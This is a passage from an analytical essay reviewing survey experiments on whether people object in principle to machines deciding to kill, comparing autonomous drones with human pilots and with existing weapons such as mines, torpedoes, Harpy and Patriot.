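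The version in which the missile succeeds is the closest of these experiments to the strike on the commander, because the army kills its target and nobody else dies. But this version again described CompNet as lacking compassion. It also did not state the odds, so participants may have thought that CompNet was lucky.

In a medical experiment with neither flaw, either a doctor or a computer decided to operate on a child who faced permanent paralysis, though the operation had a 5% chance of killing him. The operation succeeded. The 239 participants still judged the decision less permissible when the computer made it, but by only 0.62 standard deviations. So the objection remains under tighter controls, at least in a hospital, though it may be weaker than the drone experiments suggest.

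The medical result also shows that the objection extends beyond killing. Bigman and Gray found gaps of about 1.6 standard deviations when a program rather than a human made life-and-death decisions in a car, and when a computer rather than a committee decided on prisoners' parole. Those two stories did not say how the decisions turned out. Even if driverless cars cause little horror, people evidently still think a driver has a better claim to make life-and-death decisions.

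Killing may strengthen the objection. When Bigman and Gray described the deciders the same way and both decisions ended in death, the gap was 0.79 for the operation and 1.26 for the missile strike. But the stories also differ in other ways, such as the number of children who died.

#### Does the machine's lack of a mind explain the gap?

Bigman and Gray think people object because machines lack a full human mind. After the first drone story, participants rated how well each decider could think and feel. CompNet scored 2.63 out of 5 for thinking and 1.16 for feeling, while the colonel scored 3.62 and 3.28. These ratings statistically accounted for most of the gap in permissibility.

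That analysis cannot establish which came first, because disliking a decision may also lead people to attribute less mind to whoever made it. There is some evidence that it does, since participants attributed less mind to both the colonel and CompNet when the strike killed the children than when it succeeded, even though the outcome of a strike is not evidence of whether the person who fired the missile can feel fear.

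Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a human always made the decision. Bigman and Gray described Colonel Jones to 485 people, varying whether his capacity to think was high or low and whether his capacity to feel was high or low. Rated permissibility fell from 3.27 to 2.71 when his capacity to think was low, and from 3.24 to 2.76 when his capacity to feel was low. Purves and colleagues would have predicted the second drop from their example of the sociopath. If the two drops can be added, they total about one point, close to the 1.1-point gap between CompNet and the colonel when the story did not mention compassion.

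If a lack of feeling is part of the problem, a machine with feelings should be more acceptable. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of the medical computer, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions or spoke expressively and said it had them. Ratings of permissibility hardly differed (2.29 against 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine seemed uncanny, which cancelled out any benefit. But few participants can have believed that it had emotions, since its average score for feeling rose only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5.

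#### Choosing a machine without approving of it

In another of their medical experiments, which helps interpret the choices between drones, Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide on an operation. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%.

Bigman and Gray then had other participants judge only one decider each. All of them read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they could tell that 95% was unusually good. The higher success rate did not lead participants to rate the computer's decision as significantly more permissible. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 for permissibility, while a doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

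So people may choose a machine because it saves lives without coming to believe that it is right for a machine to decide. This may be true of many respondents who switched to the autonomous drone when it was safer.

### Whether the killing itself was wrong

When researchers ask about the act instead of the decider, the gap mostly disappears. In Kneer and Christen's experiment with the surrendering soldiers, ratings of the act's wrongness differed by 0.14 standard deviations between the human and the AI pilot across the three countries, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the gaps Bigman and Gray found for permissibility.

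The two cases in Kneer and Christen's story are also well matched, because both pilots have the same orders and each bombs the soldiers on purpose, so the odds hardly matter. But people judge a massacre so harshly that the scale leaves little room to rate the machine worse.

*Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023) describes a Dutch experiment with a similar result. Participants read about a car approaching a military convoy at high speed, and about an attack in which civilians died. They rated the actions of a human-controlled drone and an autonomous one as equally harmful and equally fair, but felt more anxious about the autonomous one.

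The main opposing evidence is the earlier experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, in which Americans thought a strike that had killed civilians was less ethical the more autonomous the weapon was. The results may disagree because people treat accidents and deliberate killings differently when a machine is involved.

### Judging humans by intentions and machines by results

César Hidalgo, who studies collective behaviour, and his colleagues ran more than 80 experiments comparing how people reacted to humans and machines that did the same things. They concluded that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by the outcomes.

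In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested the idea again with 625 British participants. Each read nine stories about a character, Alice, who was human for about a fifth of the participants and a machine for the rest. In one story, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In another, she plagiarises song lyrics. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was.

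Zhang and colleagues then estimated how the three ratings were related. On a scale from 0 to 1, with W for wrongness, H for perceived harm and I for perceived intention, they found:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The last term in each formula means that intention adds more to wrongness when the harm is greater. Harm on its own counts for more when Alice is a machine, and intention counts for more when she is human. Setting H to 1 shows what this implies for severe harm.

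| Act causing severe harm | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended the harm (I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| People see the act as fully intended (I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| People see the human's act as fully intended but the machine's as only half intended | 0.96 | 0.72 |

People judge a human who causes an accident more leniently because he meant no harm. They give a machine less credit for this and judge it more by the damage. When a human does harm on purpose, his intention makes the act seem much worse. A machine's apparent intention adds less, and people may also doubt that a machine intends anything, which is why the last row has the largest gap. Hidalgo's theory therefore predicts that people will judge a program that hits a school by mistake more harshly than a pilot who does the same, but will judge a program that massacres prisoners more leniently than a human who does so.

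This fits some of the evidence on weapons. People judged autonomy more harshly in Rosendorf and colleagues' story, where they probably assumed nobody had meant to kill the civilians, but not in Kneer and Christen's story of a deliberate massacre. If participants in the massacre study saw the two bombings as equally intentional, the formulas predict that they would judge the machine slightly less harshly, a difference the experiment could easily have missed. The Dutch result fits less well, because civilians died in that story too and participants still thought the two drones had acted equally fairly.

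These formulas may not hold for deliberate killing, since none of the nine stories describes one. Half of the intention ratings were 0.2 or lower, so the figures for fully intended harm extrapolate well beyond most of the data. The formula for machines also accounts for only about 27% of the variation in people's wrongness ratings.

People judge machines by whose lives they save, not just by how many. In the experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), people judged a robot lifeguard more harshly for rescuing two drunken boaters who had caused an accident than for rescuing the one innocent fisherman.

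Judgments also depend on how capable the machine is. Zhang and colleagues described Alice to some participants as a machine that could plan and act, and to others as a machine that had little ability to do either. People judged the more capable machine's actions more as they judged a human's. For a severe accident, the formulas give a wrongness of 0.41 for the capable machine, 0.58 for the less capable one and 0.37 for the human. Describing the machine as able to feel made no reliable difference. If this carries over to weapons, people might judge an accidental killing by a simple drone more harshly than the same killing by a very sophisticated one.

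The strike on the commander was fully intended. For such acts, the formulas predict that people will judge a machine's act less wrong than a human's at every level of harm, so the program's strike should seem less wrong than the pilot's. This is the earlier puzzle about intended harm, and it counts against the idea that people with the intuition think the commander suffered an extra wrong. They may think that the shot was no worse than the pilot's but that a program should not have been deciding whether to take it. Participants in these experiments were not asked how wrong it was to kill a liable target when the strike went as planned, so the prediction is untested.

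### Who gets the blame

Blame follows a different pattern because people can divide it between the machine and the humans around it. Kneer and Christen's participants did this when they held the general more responsible for sending the AI.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy in three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This is compatible with Kneer and Christen's result, since an operator has less to do with the decision when the machine makes it, whereas a general still chooses to send the machine. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, in which autonomy did not affect how much people blamed commanders and operators.

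Zwald and colleagues also found that the level of autonomy had little effect on people's trust in the system's reliability, but interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, fell as autonomy increased. If people objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they expected more mistakes, trust in reliability should have fallen too. However, the 300 Americans who estimated error rates for Rosendorf and colleagues did expect more mistakes from the autonomous drone, so the evidence is mixed. People may answer differently when they estimate each drone's error rate than when they say how much they trust a system.

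People can blame a human and a machine differently even when both have the same orders. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) described a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that could strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding, but blame differed. In a later version summarised by Sundvall and colleagues, the decider had orders to launch. People blamed the human pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for either, and when it disobeyed, they blamed it less than a pilot who did the same. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify what he does, and are slower to see a machine that way. Their results leave out people who were uncomfortable making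 moral judgments about a machine, 28% for the AI and 49% for the drone. Some of them may have felt most strongly that machines should not decide to kill.

*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) reports a University of Essex study, led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry, in which people held robots more responsible for the same deaths when the description made them sound more sophisticated. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about capable machines, but the study compares machines with each other, so it can't show whether people blame a machine more than a human.

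Blame is therefore a poor measure of how much people object to a machine's decision. A person who thinks CompNet should never have had the power to fire may blame it very little for the result, just as they might blame a small child very little for an accident with a gun and put more of the blame on whoever gave the child the gun.

### Whether people support the strike

Support seems to fall when a machine decides, as in Rosendorf and colleagues' earlier experiment, but how much it falls varies a lot. In Japan, Arai and Matsumoto found a much weaker preference for human control than the American drone surveys suggest.

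Their respondents imagined being a decision-maker in a country at war, rather than judging a past killing, and considered a battle in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties: 10 of their own soldiers, 100 enemy fighters and 100 enemy civilians. Using an autonomous weapon would cause 100 casualties, all from the enemy country. A second scenario replaced the autonomous weapon with a remote-controlled one, and a third made Japan the country defending itself.

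Arai and Matsumoto call this a randomised controlled experiment, but every respondent answered all three scenarios, and only the order of the scenarios and questions was randomised. The scenario is also a poor test of a machine against soldiers, because the machine saves so many lives. Comparing the autonomous weapon with the remote-controlled one is fairer. Among the 445 people (out of 1,200) whose answers passed the quality checks, 49% would use the autonomous weapon and 57% the remote-controlled one.

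They report that this difference is not significant. However, the difference is between 217 people and 254, and a standard test that treats the answers as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.01. Because the same people answered both questions, a paired test would probably be more sensitive. The Japanese survey is therefore better read as evidence of a small preference for human control than as evidence of no preference.

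The respondents' other answers show how hard it is to get people to think of outcomes as equal. When Arai and Matsumoto asked whether the autonomous weapon would increase or reduce civilian casualties in the enemy country, 37% said it would increase them. This was impossible in the story, because the weapon caused 100 casualties altogether and sending soldiers caused 100 among civilians alone. Some respondents may have been comparing the weapon with having no battle at all, but others must have ignored the figures or refused to believe them. Of those who thought the weapon would reduce civilian casualties, 78% would use it, compared with 41% of those who thought it would increase them.

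Arai and Matsumoto also asked the 107 people who refused to use the autonomous weapon to choose their reason from a short list. Of these, 51 chose that it is against human dignity for machines to kill and injure people, 31 that machines cannot be held responsible for accidents, and only 13 technical failure. These answers seem to support the dignity explanation more than the American results do, in which most people saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. But the Japanese dignity option, like the most popular option in the Ipsos poll, nearly restates the intuition that machines should not decide to kill, so people might have picked it whatever they thought about dignity.

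A more direct test of support may be coming. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes an experiment with representative samples of Americans and Israelis. Lushenko and his colleagues varied whether an operator or a machine had the authority to decide on a drone strike, and how words or pictures presented the targets. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The paper gives the design and Lushenko's predictions, but no results.

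The design matters because two common claims about dehumanisation imply opposite effects on support for a strike. Campaigners say that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, while scholars of dehumanisation say that the public accepts killing more readily when it sees the victims as less than human. If both are right, letting a machine decide could raise support for a strike, or at least offset some of the objection to the machine. In Lushenko's earlier studies, support for American drone strikes was highest among people who read nothing about the target's skin colour, sex or location. The targets in most of the stories about autonomous weapons are just as anonymous. If people object to the machine on the victim's behalf, their objection should grow when they learn more about him.

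## Do people hold the objection as a principle or on conditions?

Support for autonomous weapons rises when people learn of something the weapons would achieve. In 2016, Horowitz and Carpenter publicly debated what this shows.

Carpenter and Horowitz's dispute began with the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" for conduct that no treaty yet covers. Human Rights Watch had cited the clause against autonomous weapons, and Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to find out whether they were as repelled as the campaigners claimed. A majority opposed the weapons. Horowitz then asked a new sample a version of her question, but gave some respondents a scenario to read first.

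Among people who read no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, in figures Carpenter quoted on Duck of Minerva. Support was 61% among people who read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. It was 41% among people who read that the weapons were for attack and worked no better. The promised benefits seem to have raised support by about 20 percentage points, since 41% is close to the 38% support among people who read no scenario. The two scenarios differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so comparing them doesn't show which benefit mattered more.

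Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual", and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience.

### Did the scenarios measure conscience?

Carpenter objected that survey designers can get almost any answer by asking leading questions. She wrote that Horowitz's scenarios offered only reasons in favour, although her own respondents had volunteered plenty of reasons against, such as civilian deaths and malfunctioning robots. Her main complaint was that he had measured when people will set their moral views aside for practical reasons, rather than the views themselves. She compared his scenarios to the story of the ticking time bomb, in which torture is the only way to save a city. The story persuades some people to accept torture, but most Americans still opposed it throughout the Bush years.

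She also pointed out that 50% of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after reading his scenarios. That figure must come from the less favourable scenarios or from an average, because 61% supported the weapons in the most favourable one.

Horowitz replied that he had been testing whether context changes opinion and had never claimed to measure conscience. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, so not every scenario promoted them. He left out a scenario in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed. He also doubted that her plain question was neutral, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and many people have no settled opinion on a subject they have hardly thought about. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz,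 2016), a longer version of the reply, adds that a judgment of conscience can take costs and benefits into account, unless one reads the Martens clause as forbidding any appeal to consequences.

Carpenter answered in the comments that he had asked people "to turn their consciences off" for long enough to complete his survey.

An officer who sends a machine so that none of her soldiers will die is acting on a moral reason, even if she is also acting in the national interest. Carpenter reported in Good Authority that supporters in her survey mostly wrote about protecting "our troops", which she did not count as humanitarian thinking. But a person can care about the lives of her own country's soldiers for the same reason she cares about anyone's.

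Horowitz was also right that a question without a scenario measures more than conscience. People who are told nothing about a weapon make their own assumptions about it. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans to estimate error rates, they expected the autonomous drone to hit the wrong target more often. Some of the 48% were presumably objecting to mistakes they expected the weapon to make.

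Horowitz's own later work lends some support to Carpenter's suspicion about leading questions. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a student newspaper's account of a lecture, reports his finding that people were more willing to deploy the weapons when a question framed the issue in terms of costs and benefits instead of morality, even when told that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If that finding holds, part of the rise in support in the 2016 experiment may have come from the way the scenarios directed people's attention to costs and benefits.

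But Carpenter was right that Horowitz's experiment can't show whether people had a moral objection. A person who opposes the weapons until she reads that they would save soldiers would give the same answers whether she had no moral objection or had one and decided that the soldiers mattered more.

### Four kinds of objector

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) later tried to separate these people in *Morally opposed?*, which sorts attitudes to autonomous weapons by two questions. The first is whether a person holds the view with moral conviction, as a matter of right and wrong and not just preference. The second is whether the person is concerned with what the weapons are or with what happens when armies use them. Horowitz and Maxey argue that the answers determine how stable an attitude will be.

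The two questions give four categories. *Morally Opposed?*, a working paper (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), named them moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skeptics. It described the second question slightly differently, as one about effectiveness, but the names fit the later scheme well. The table gives invented examples of what each kind of opponent might say about the strike on the commander.

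| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| **With moral conviction** | Moral outcome: "Next time it will kill a child." | Moral instinct: "A machine should not decide that." |
| **Without moral conviction** | Operational outcome: "It will miss, and he'll get away." | Technology skeptic: "I don't like handing things over to computers." |

Carpenter's argument leaves out the category of moral outcome. Someone in this category objects on moral grounds, but would stop objecting if the machine spared more civilians than a pilot did. That change of mind would be as much a matter of conscience as the original objection. Moral instinct is the category closest to the intuition that machines should not decide to kill.

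Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. So even if most opponents call their objection moral, they may not all share the intuition.

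A person may fit more than one category; opponents in the Ipsos poll ticked two reasons on average. The scheme also sorts objections by their grounds, not their strength. Two people may both think that a machine should not decide to kill, but one would accept it to save a single soldier and the other would not, even to save a thousand.

### How people in nine countries answered "never"

Jungherr and colleagues tried to measure objection in principle directly in a survey of 9,000 people. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with three statements: that no machine should ever decide on life and death unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons break basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Each person's score for principled opposition was the average of the three answers.

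Respondents also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three harmed nobody directly: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupted enemy communications. Two others were identifying targets for air strikes and suggesting attacks during a battle. The sixth was a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention. The table gives average answers to three of the questions.

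| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death | AI suggests attacks | AI system destroys enemy units by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.49 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
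| United States | 6.05 | 4.83 | 4.31 |

The system that acts by itself had the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, and their remark about the United Kingdom is correct only if it is 4.) So in eight countries people agreed strongly, on average, that machines should never decide on life and death, but rated a machine that destroys enemy units by itself as slightly more appropriate than not.

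Averages can't show how many individuals gave both answers, but the link between the two was weak. Jungherr and colleagues estimated how much a person's rating changes when one attitude rises by a standard deviation and the others stay the same. For all six uses together, principled opposition made almost no difference (−0.02 points). This is to be expected if people object specifically to a machine's deciding to kill, because they could still accept an AI that recommends evacuation routes. For the system that acts by itself, where such an objection should lower ratings, the figure was only −0.17. Two people two standard deviations apart in principled opposition would differ by about a third of a point in how they rate that system. Belief in the benefits of AI had about four times the effect (0.74).

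The question about the system is part of the explanation, because it described a *defence* system and "enemy units" could be tanks or missiles as easily as people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that asking about an attack system would probably have shown a stronger link. Some respondents may not have noticed that the question was about killing.

The score for principled opposition also reflects more than principle. Jungherr and colleagues meant it to exclude objections that depend on how well the weapons perform, but someone who expects the weapons to kill the wrong people could sincerely call them morally unacceptable for that reason. Agreeing with any of the three statements raises the score, so it also partly measures how readily people agree with statements in general. Respondents who tend to pick high numbers would score high on principled opposition and also rate the weapon highly,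 which would hide some of the link between principled opposition and rejecting the weapon. The same habit may help to explain why people who saw more risk in AI rated the autonomous system as *more* appropriate.

Some of the strongest objectors may be missing from the last column. The share of people who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from about 7% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with high scores for principled opposition were more likely to do so. In the United States, 928 people gave an opinion on whether machines should ever decide on life and death, and 779 rated the autonomous system. If another 149 people had all given it the lowest score, the average would still have been about 3.8, which does not amount to a rejection.

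Another pair of answers from the same survey suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people who agree with a "never" statement in a questionnaire often accept exceptions to it. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, people agreed on average that military force is never justified. They also agreed that their country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. In Taiwan the averages were 5.48 and 5.31. Few of these people can have been both pacifists and advocates of armed defence. Those who agreed that force is never justified were probably expressing a strong dislike of it, without thinking of the exception for invaders that they accepted in their other answer.

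An American poll shows a similar gap. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, asked 2,200 adults whether decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 75% said they should. When asked whether AI weapons should *ever* be allowed to decide by themselves to take a life in war, 57% said no, 29% said yes and the rest were unsure. So at least 18% of respondents wanted human judgment involved but did not rule out every exception.

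### If a rival builds them first

Of the possible exceptions, pollsters have asked most about foreign rivals. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, the survey covered 3,128 adults, and the share who "strongly" supported developing them roughly doubled, to 25%.

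The Axios headline claims more than these numbers prove. Support rose by 14 points, and 13% of respondents had taken neither side at first, so nearly all of the new supporters could in principle have come from that group. Some opponents probably switched, but the totals don't show how many. The question was also about developing the weapons, and a person might accept that in the hope that nobody would ever use them.

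An experiment points the same way. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for the weapons rose among those who learned that other countries were already developing them. They conclude that concern for security can "override" opposition. But support rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies, and an ally's weapons pose little threat. Some people may have reasoned that a weapon friendly democracies are building can't be so bad, or that their own country would no longer be the one to start an arms race.

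The news about rivals is useful evidence because it is unrelated to how well the weapons work. If people opposed an American autonomous weapon only because it might shoot civilians, learning about a Chinese one would give them a new reason to support the American weapon without making it seem any safer. When Horowitz told people that the weapons were more effective, however, he may have removed the objection itself.

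Alongside this rise in support, many people want the weapons banned. In the summer of 2025 the University of Maryland gave 1,202 Americans a briefing on the arguments for and against a treaty. Experts on both sides had checked the briefing for balance, which brings the survey close to the even-handed one that Carpenter had asked for. Of those surveyed, 74% favoured working towards a treaty to ban the weapons and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% a year earlier. DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

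A person can hold both views without contradiction. Her first choice may be that nobody has autonomous weapons, and her last that only her country's enemies have them. A treaty offers the first outcome, and Gallup's question asked her to imagine avoiding the second. Governments have taken the same position on other weapons. Many of the states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war, reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. This did not mean they saw nothing wrong with poison gas. But someone who is simply afraid of autonomous weapons would rank the outcomes in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a person's objection is moral.

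### Giving way without changing one's mind

An objection can be deeply rooted and still be outweighed, but surveys of this kind often treat these as alternatives. Peace Research Center Prague, for instance, asks whether negative attitudes reflect "deeply rooted moral objections or more flexible judgments". A promise can be both binding and outweighed. Suppose a woman misses an appointment with a friend because she stops to take an injured cyclist to hospital. She was right to break her promise, but it still counted, which is why she rings her friend to apologise and would have kept the appointment if an ambulance had been there.

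A non-contingent objection can be outweighed, so it need not be *absolute*. Someone who would permit torture to save a city can still object to torture in principle. People who write about polls often miss this distinction and treat anyone who accepts the weapon in some scenario as having no objection in principle, a standard that would exclude almost every moral view.

People who stop opposing an autonomous weapon when told it would kill fewer civilians may or may not object to a machine's deciding to kill. For example, Anna has no such objection, but she opposes an autonomous drone because she expects it to kill three more civilians per hundred strikes than a pilot would. Ben expects the drone and the pilot to kill equally many, but he objects to the machine's deciding, strongly enough that he would accept up to three more civilian deaths per hundred strikes to keep the pilot. A researcher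 then convinces them both that the drone would kill five fewer civilians per hundred strikes than the pilot. Anna now has no reason to oppose it, while Ben still has his objection but considers saving five lives more important. Both drop their opposition, so the survey counts both as people whose opposition depended on the circumstances.

The researcher could tell Anna and Ben apart by convincing both that the risks are exactly equal. Anna would then have no preference, while Ben would still want the pilot. The equal-risk groups in the experiments on error rates were an imperfect attempt at this.

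Another way is to ask people what they think of letting the machine decide after they have accepted it. We would expect Anna to say that nothing is wrong with letting the better machine decide, and Ben to say that it is a pity or that the machine still ought not to decide. In Bigman and Gray's medical experiments, a higher success rate led people to choose the computer but not to judge its decision significantly more permissible, which hints at answers like Ben's. However, different people did the choosing and the judging, and the experiments did not involve weapons.

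This doesn't show that the people who switched in Horowitz's experiment were like Ben. Many may have been like Anna, and Horowitz and Maxey's results suggest that the public includes both. The size of the benefit also matters. If people dropped their opposition for a trivial gain, it would be fair to call their objection weak, even if it was sincere. We can learn little about this from the scenarios and polls, because "more effective" could describe a gain of any size, and giving up a principle in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent.

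Pollsters could learn more by reversing Gallup's question. They could take the people who accepted autonomous weapons because a rival had them, and ask what their country should do if the rival verifiably scrapped its own. People who still objected to the weapons but thought other concerns outweighed the objection should want their country to scrap its weapons too, while people who no longer saw anything wrong with them would have no moral reason to give them up.

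## Is the intuition consistent with landmines, homing weapons and automatic air defences?

Armies have used landmines for more than a century, and a mine kills without any human choosing the victim. A homing torpedo can do the same, and so can an air-defence system that its crew has left on automatic. Critics of the intuition use these weapons to argue as follows:

1. Some weapons that armies already use kill people without a human choosing the victim.
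2. Most people accept at least some of these weapons.
3. They do not differ from an autonomous drone in any way that matters morally.
4. So either the accepted weapons are wrong too, or it is not wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill.

Sparrow described this move in a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs (*EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). He said people who want to calm the debate point to an anti-tank mine, which nobody controls remotely and which "decides when to explode". He thought people call a technology radically new to get attention or funding, but deny it is new when they want to reassure everyone. He accepted that if a mine chooses whom to kill, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time. But someone who thinks choosing takes more than a narrow automatic procedure could doubt the third premise.

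### What sets these weapons off

A pressure mine explodes when enough weight pushes down the plate above its fuse. A footstep is enough to set off an anti-personnel mine, while an anti-tank mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle.

An acoustic homing torpedo carries underwater microphones. Early models, from the Second World War, compared the propeller noise on either side and steered towards the louder one. The captain usually fired at a ship he had already found, but the torpedo could follow a different one. German submarines dived after firing in case the torpedo turned back and followed them. Sparrow's other example, an American weapon called CAPTOR, is a tethered torpedo that launches when its sensors detect a submarine. The people who laid it need not know that the submarine exists.

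The Israeli Harpy is a cruise missile that circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys the radar. Horowitz points out that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school, so whoever launches it has to make sure there is a lawful target for it to find.

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies each threat and fires. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires. The operator can still stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen armed forces have guns of this type.

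The American Patriot system uses missiles to do a similar job over a much larger area. Its computer uses features such as speed, height and flight path to classify whatever the radar detects. The crew can approve each launch or let the computer launch missiles automatically.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide. They trusted the computer and fired. Horowitz notes that nobody had to answer personally for the malfunction.

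A rule that a human must approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because humans approved the launch that killed them. Official reviews called for better ways of identifying aircraft and closer supervision of the system, and armies went on using Patriots. The reviewers and the armies treated the deaths as a reason to improve the system, not as proof that computers should have no part in such decisions.

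### Looking for a difference that matters

Torpedoes, the Harpy and automatic air defences search for machines, whereas the drone searched for a man. When Phalanx stops a missile, nobody dies, so someone who thinks machines should not decide to kill has no reason to object. But Phalanx and Patriot also fire at aircraft with people in them, and a torpedo can drown everyone in a submarine. The officer who fires the torpedo knows this, just as the officer who launched the drone knew that a man would die.

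One reply is that warships are easier to recognise than fighters. Sparrow makes this point about war under the sea, but it depends on the drone being likely to mistake its target, so it no longer applies when the drone finds the right man. Another reply is that a torpedo, unlike the drone's program, doesn't sort people. It follows a noise, and the sailors die because they are on board. Still, it is hard to see why the sailors should prefer a weapon that takes no account of them.

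Horowitz also thinks that some devices aimed at people are less troubling than others. One example is a clearly labelled electric fence around a place that only an attacker would enter. Another is a South Korean gun, with some automatic targeting features, that points at the demilitarised zone along the border with the North. Anyone it could hit would almost certainly be a lawful combatant. If most people agree with him about the gun, then whether the target is a machine or a person cannot be the only thing that matters.

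Whether a weapon is defensive doesn't seem to explain whether people accept it. Phalanx and Patriot only defend, but people also accept torpedoes and the Harpy, which attack. Most countries have banned mines, even though they are largely defensive. Manila Bulletin's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) reports that Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, called mines "one of the most important elements of the defense structure" on the country's borders with Russia and Belarus.

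Sometimes a human has already picked the target. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, usually chooses an aircraft that he can see only on long-range radar, and the missile then steers itself. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons semiautonomous, because they attack only targets that a person has selected. This matters to anyone who thinks that somebody has to decide that the victim should die. But nobody selects the particular target of CAPTOR, the Harpy or a Phalanx on automatic. The people who use these weapons choose at most a type of target, as the officer did when she gave the drone a description.

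A weaker requirement would be that whoever activates the weapon can be confident that only proper targets will set it off. A ship's crew under missile attack can often be confident of this, unlike someone who mines a village path. However, an officer with a good enough description of her target could be confident too, and people with the intuition still object to her strike.

Weapons also differ in how far and how long they operate. Horowitz thinks a cruise missile that could search for days and fly around the world would raise questions that today's weapons do not. Limits on area and time help because they let a commander predict what the weapon will meet. Sparrow described an American design of the early 2000s, LOCAAS, that would look for targets such as armoured vehicles within an area of 33 square miles. A mine stays in one place but can kill decades later, which is part of what is wrong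 with mines. The drone, however, may have searched one valley for an hour, which would make it about as limited as a Harpy.

The remaining difference usually listed is between simple and complex triggers. Nobody thinks a pressure plate makes a judgment, whereas a program that recognises people seems to make one. A simple trigger also leaves more of the decision to the person who sets it. Skerker and colleagues relied on this when they exempted unsophisticated weapons, which they regard as tools, from their contract between combatants.

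Horowitz, who credits the point to Scharre, argues that a safer weapon can raise more questions about dignity. A more advanced Harpy might check whether a radar was on top of a hospital and not attack if it was. It would kill fewer patients, but the machine would now be making the targeting decision. Someone who objects only to complex triggers therefore has to find the safer weapon more objectionable in at least one respect.

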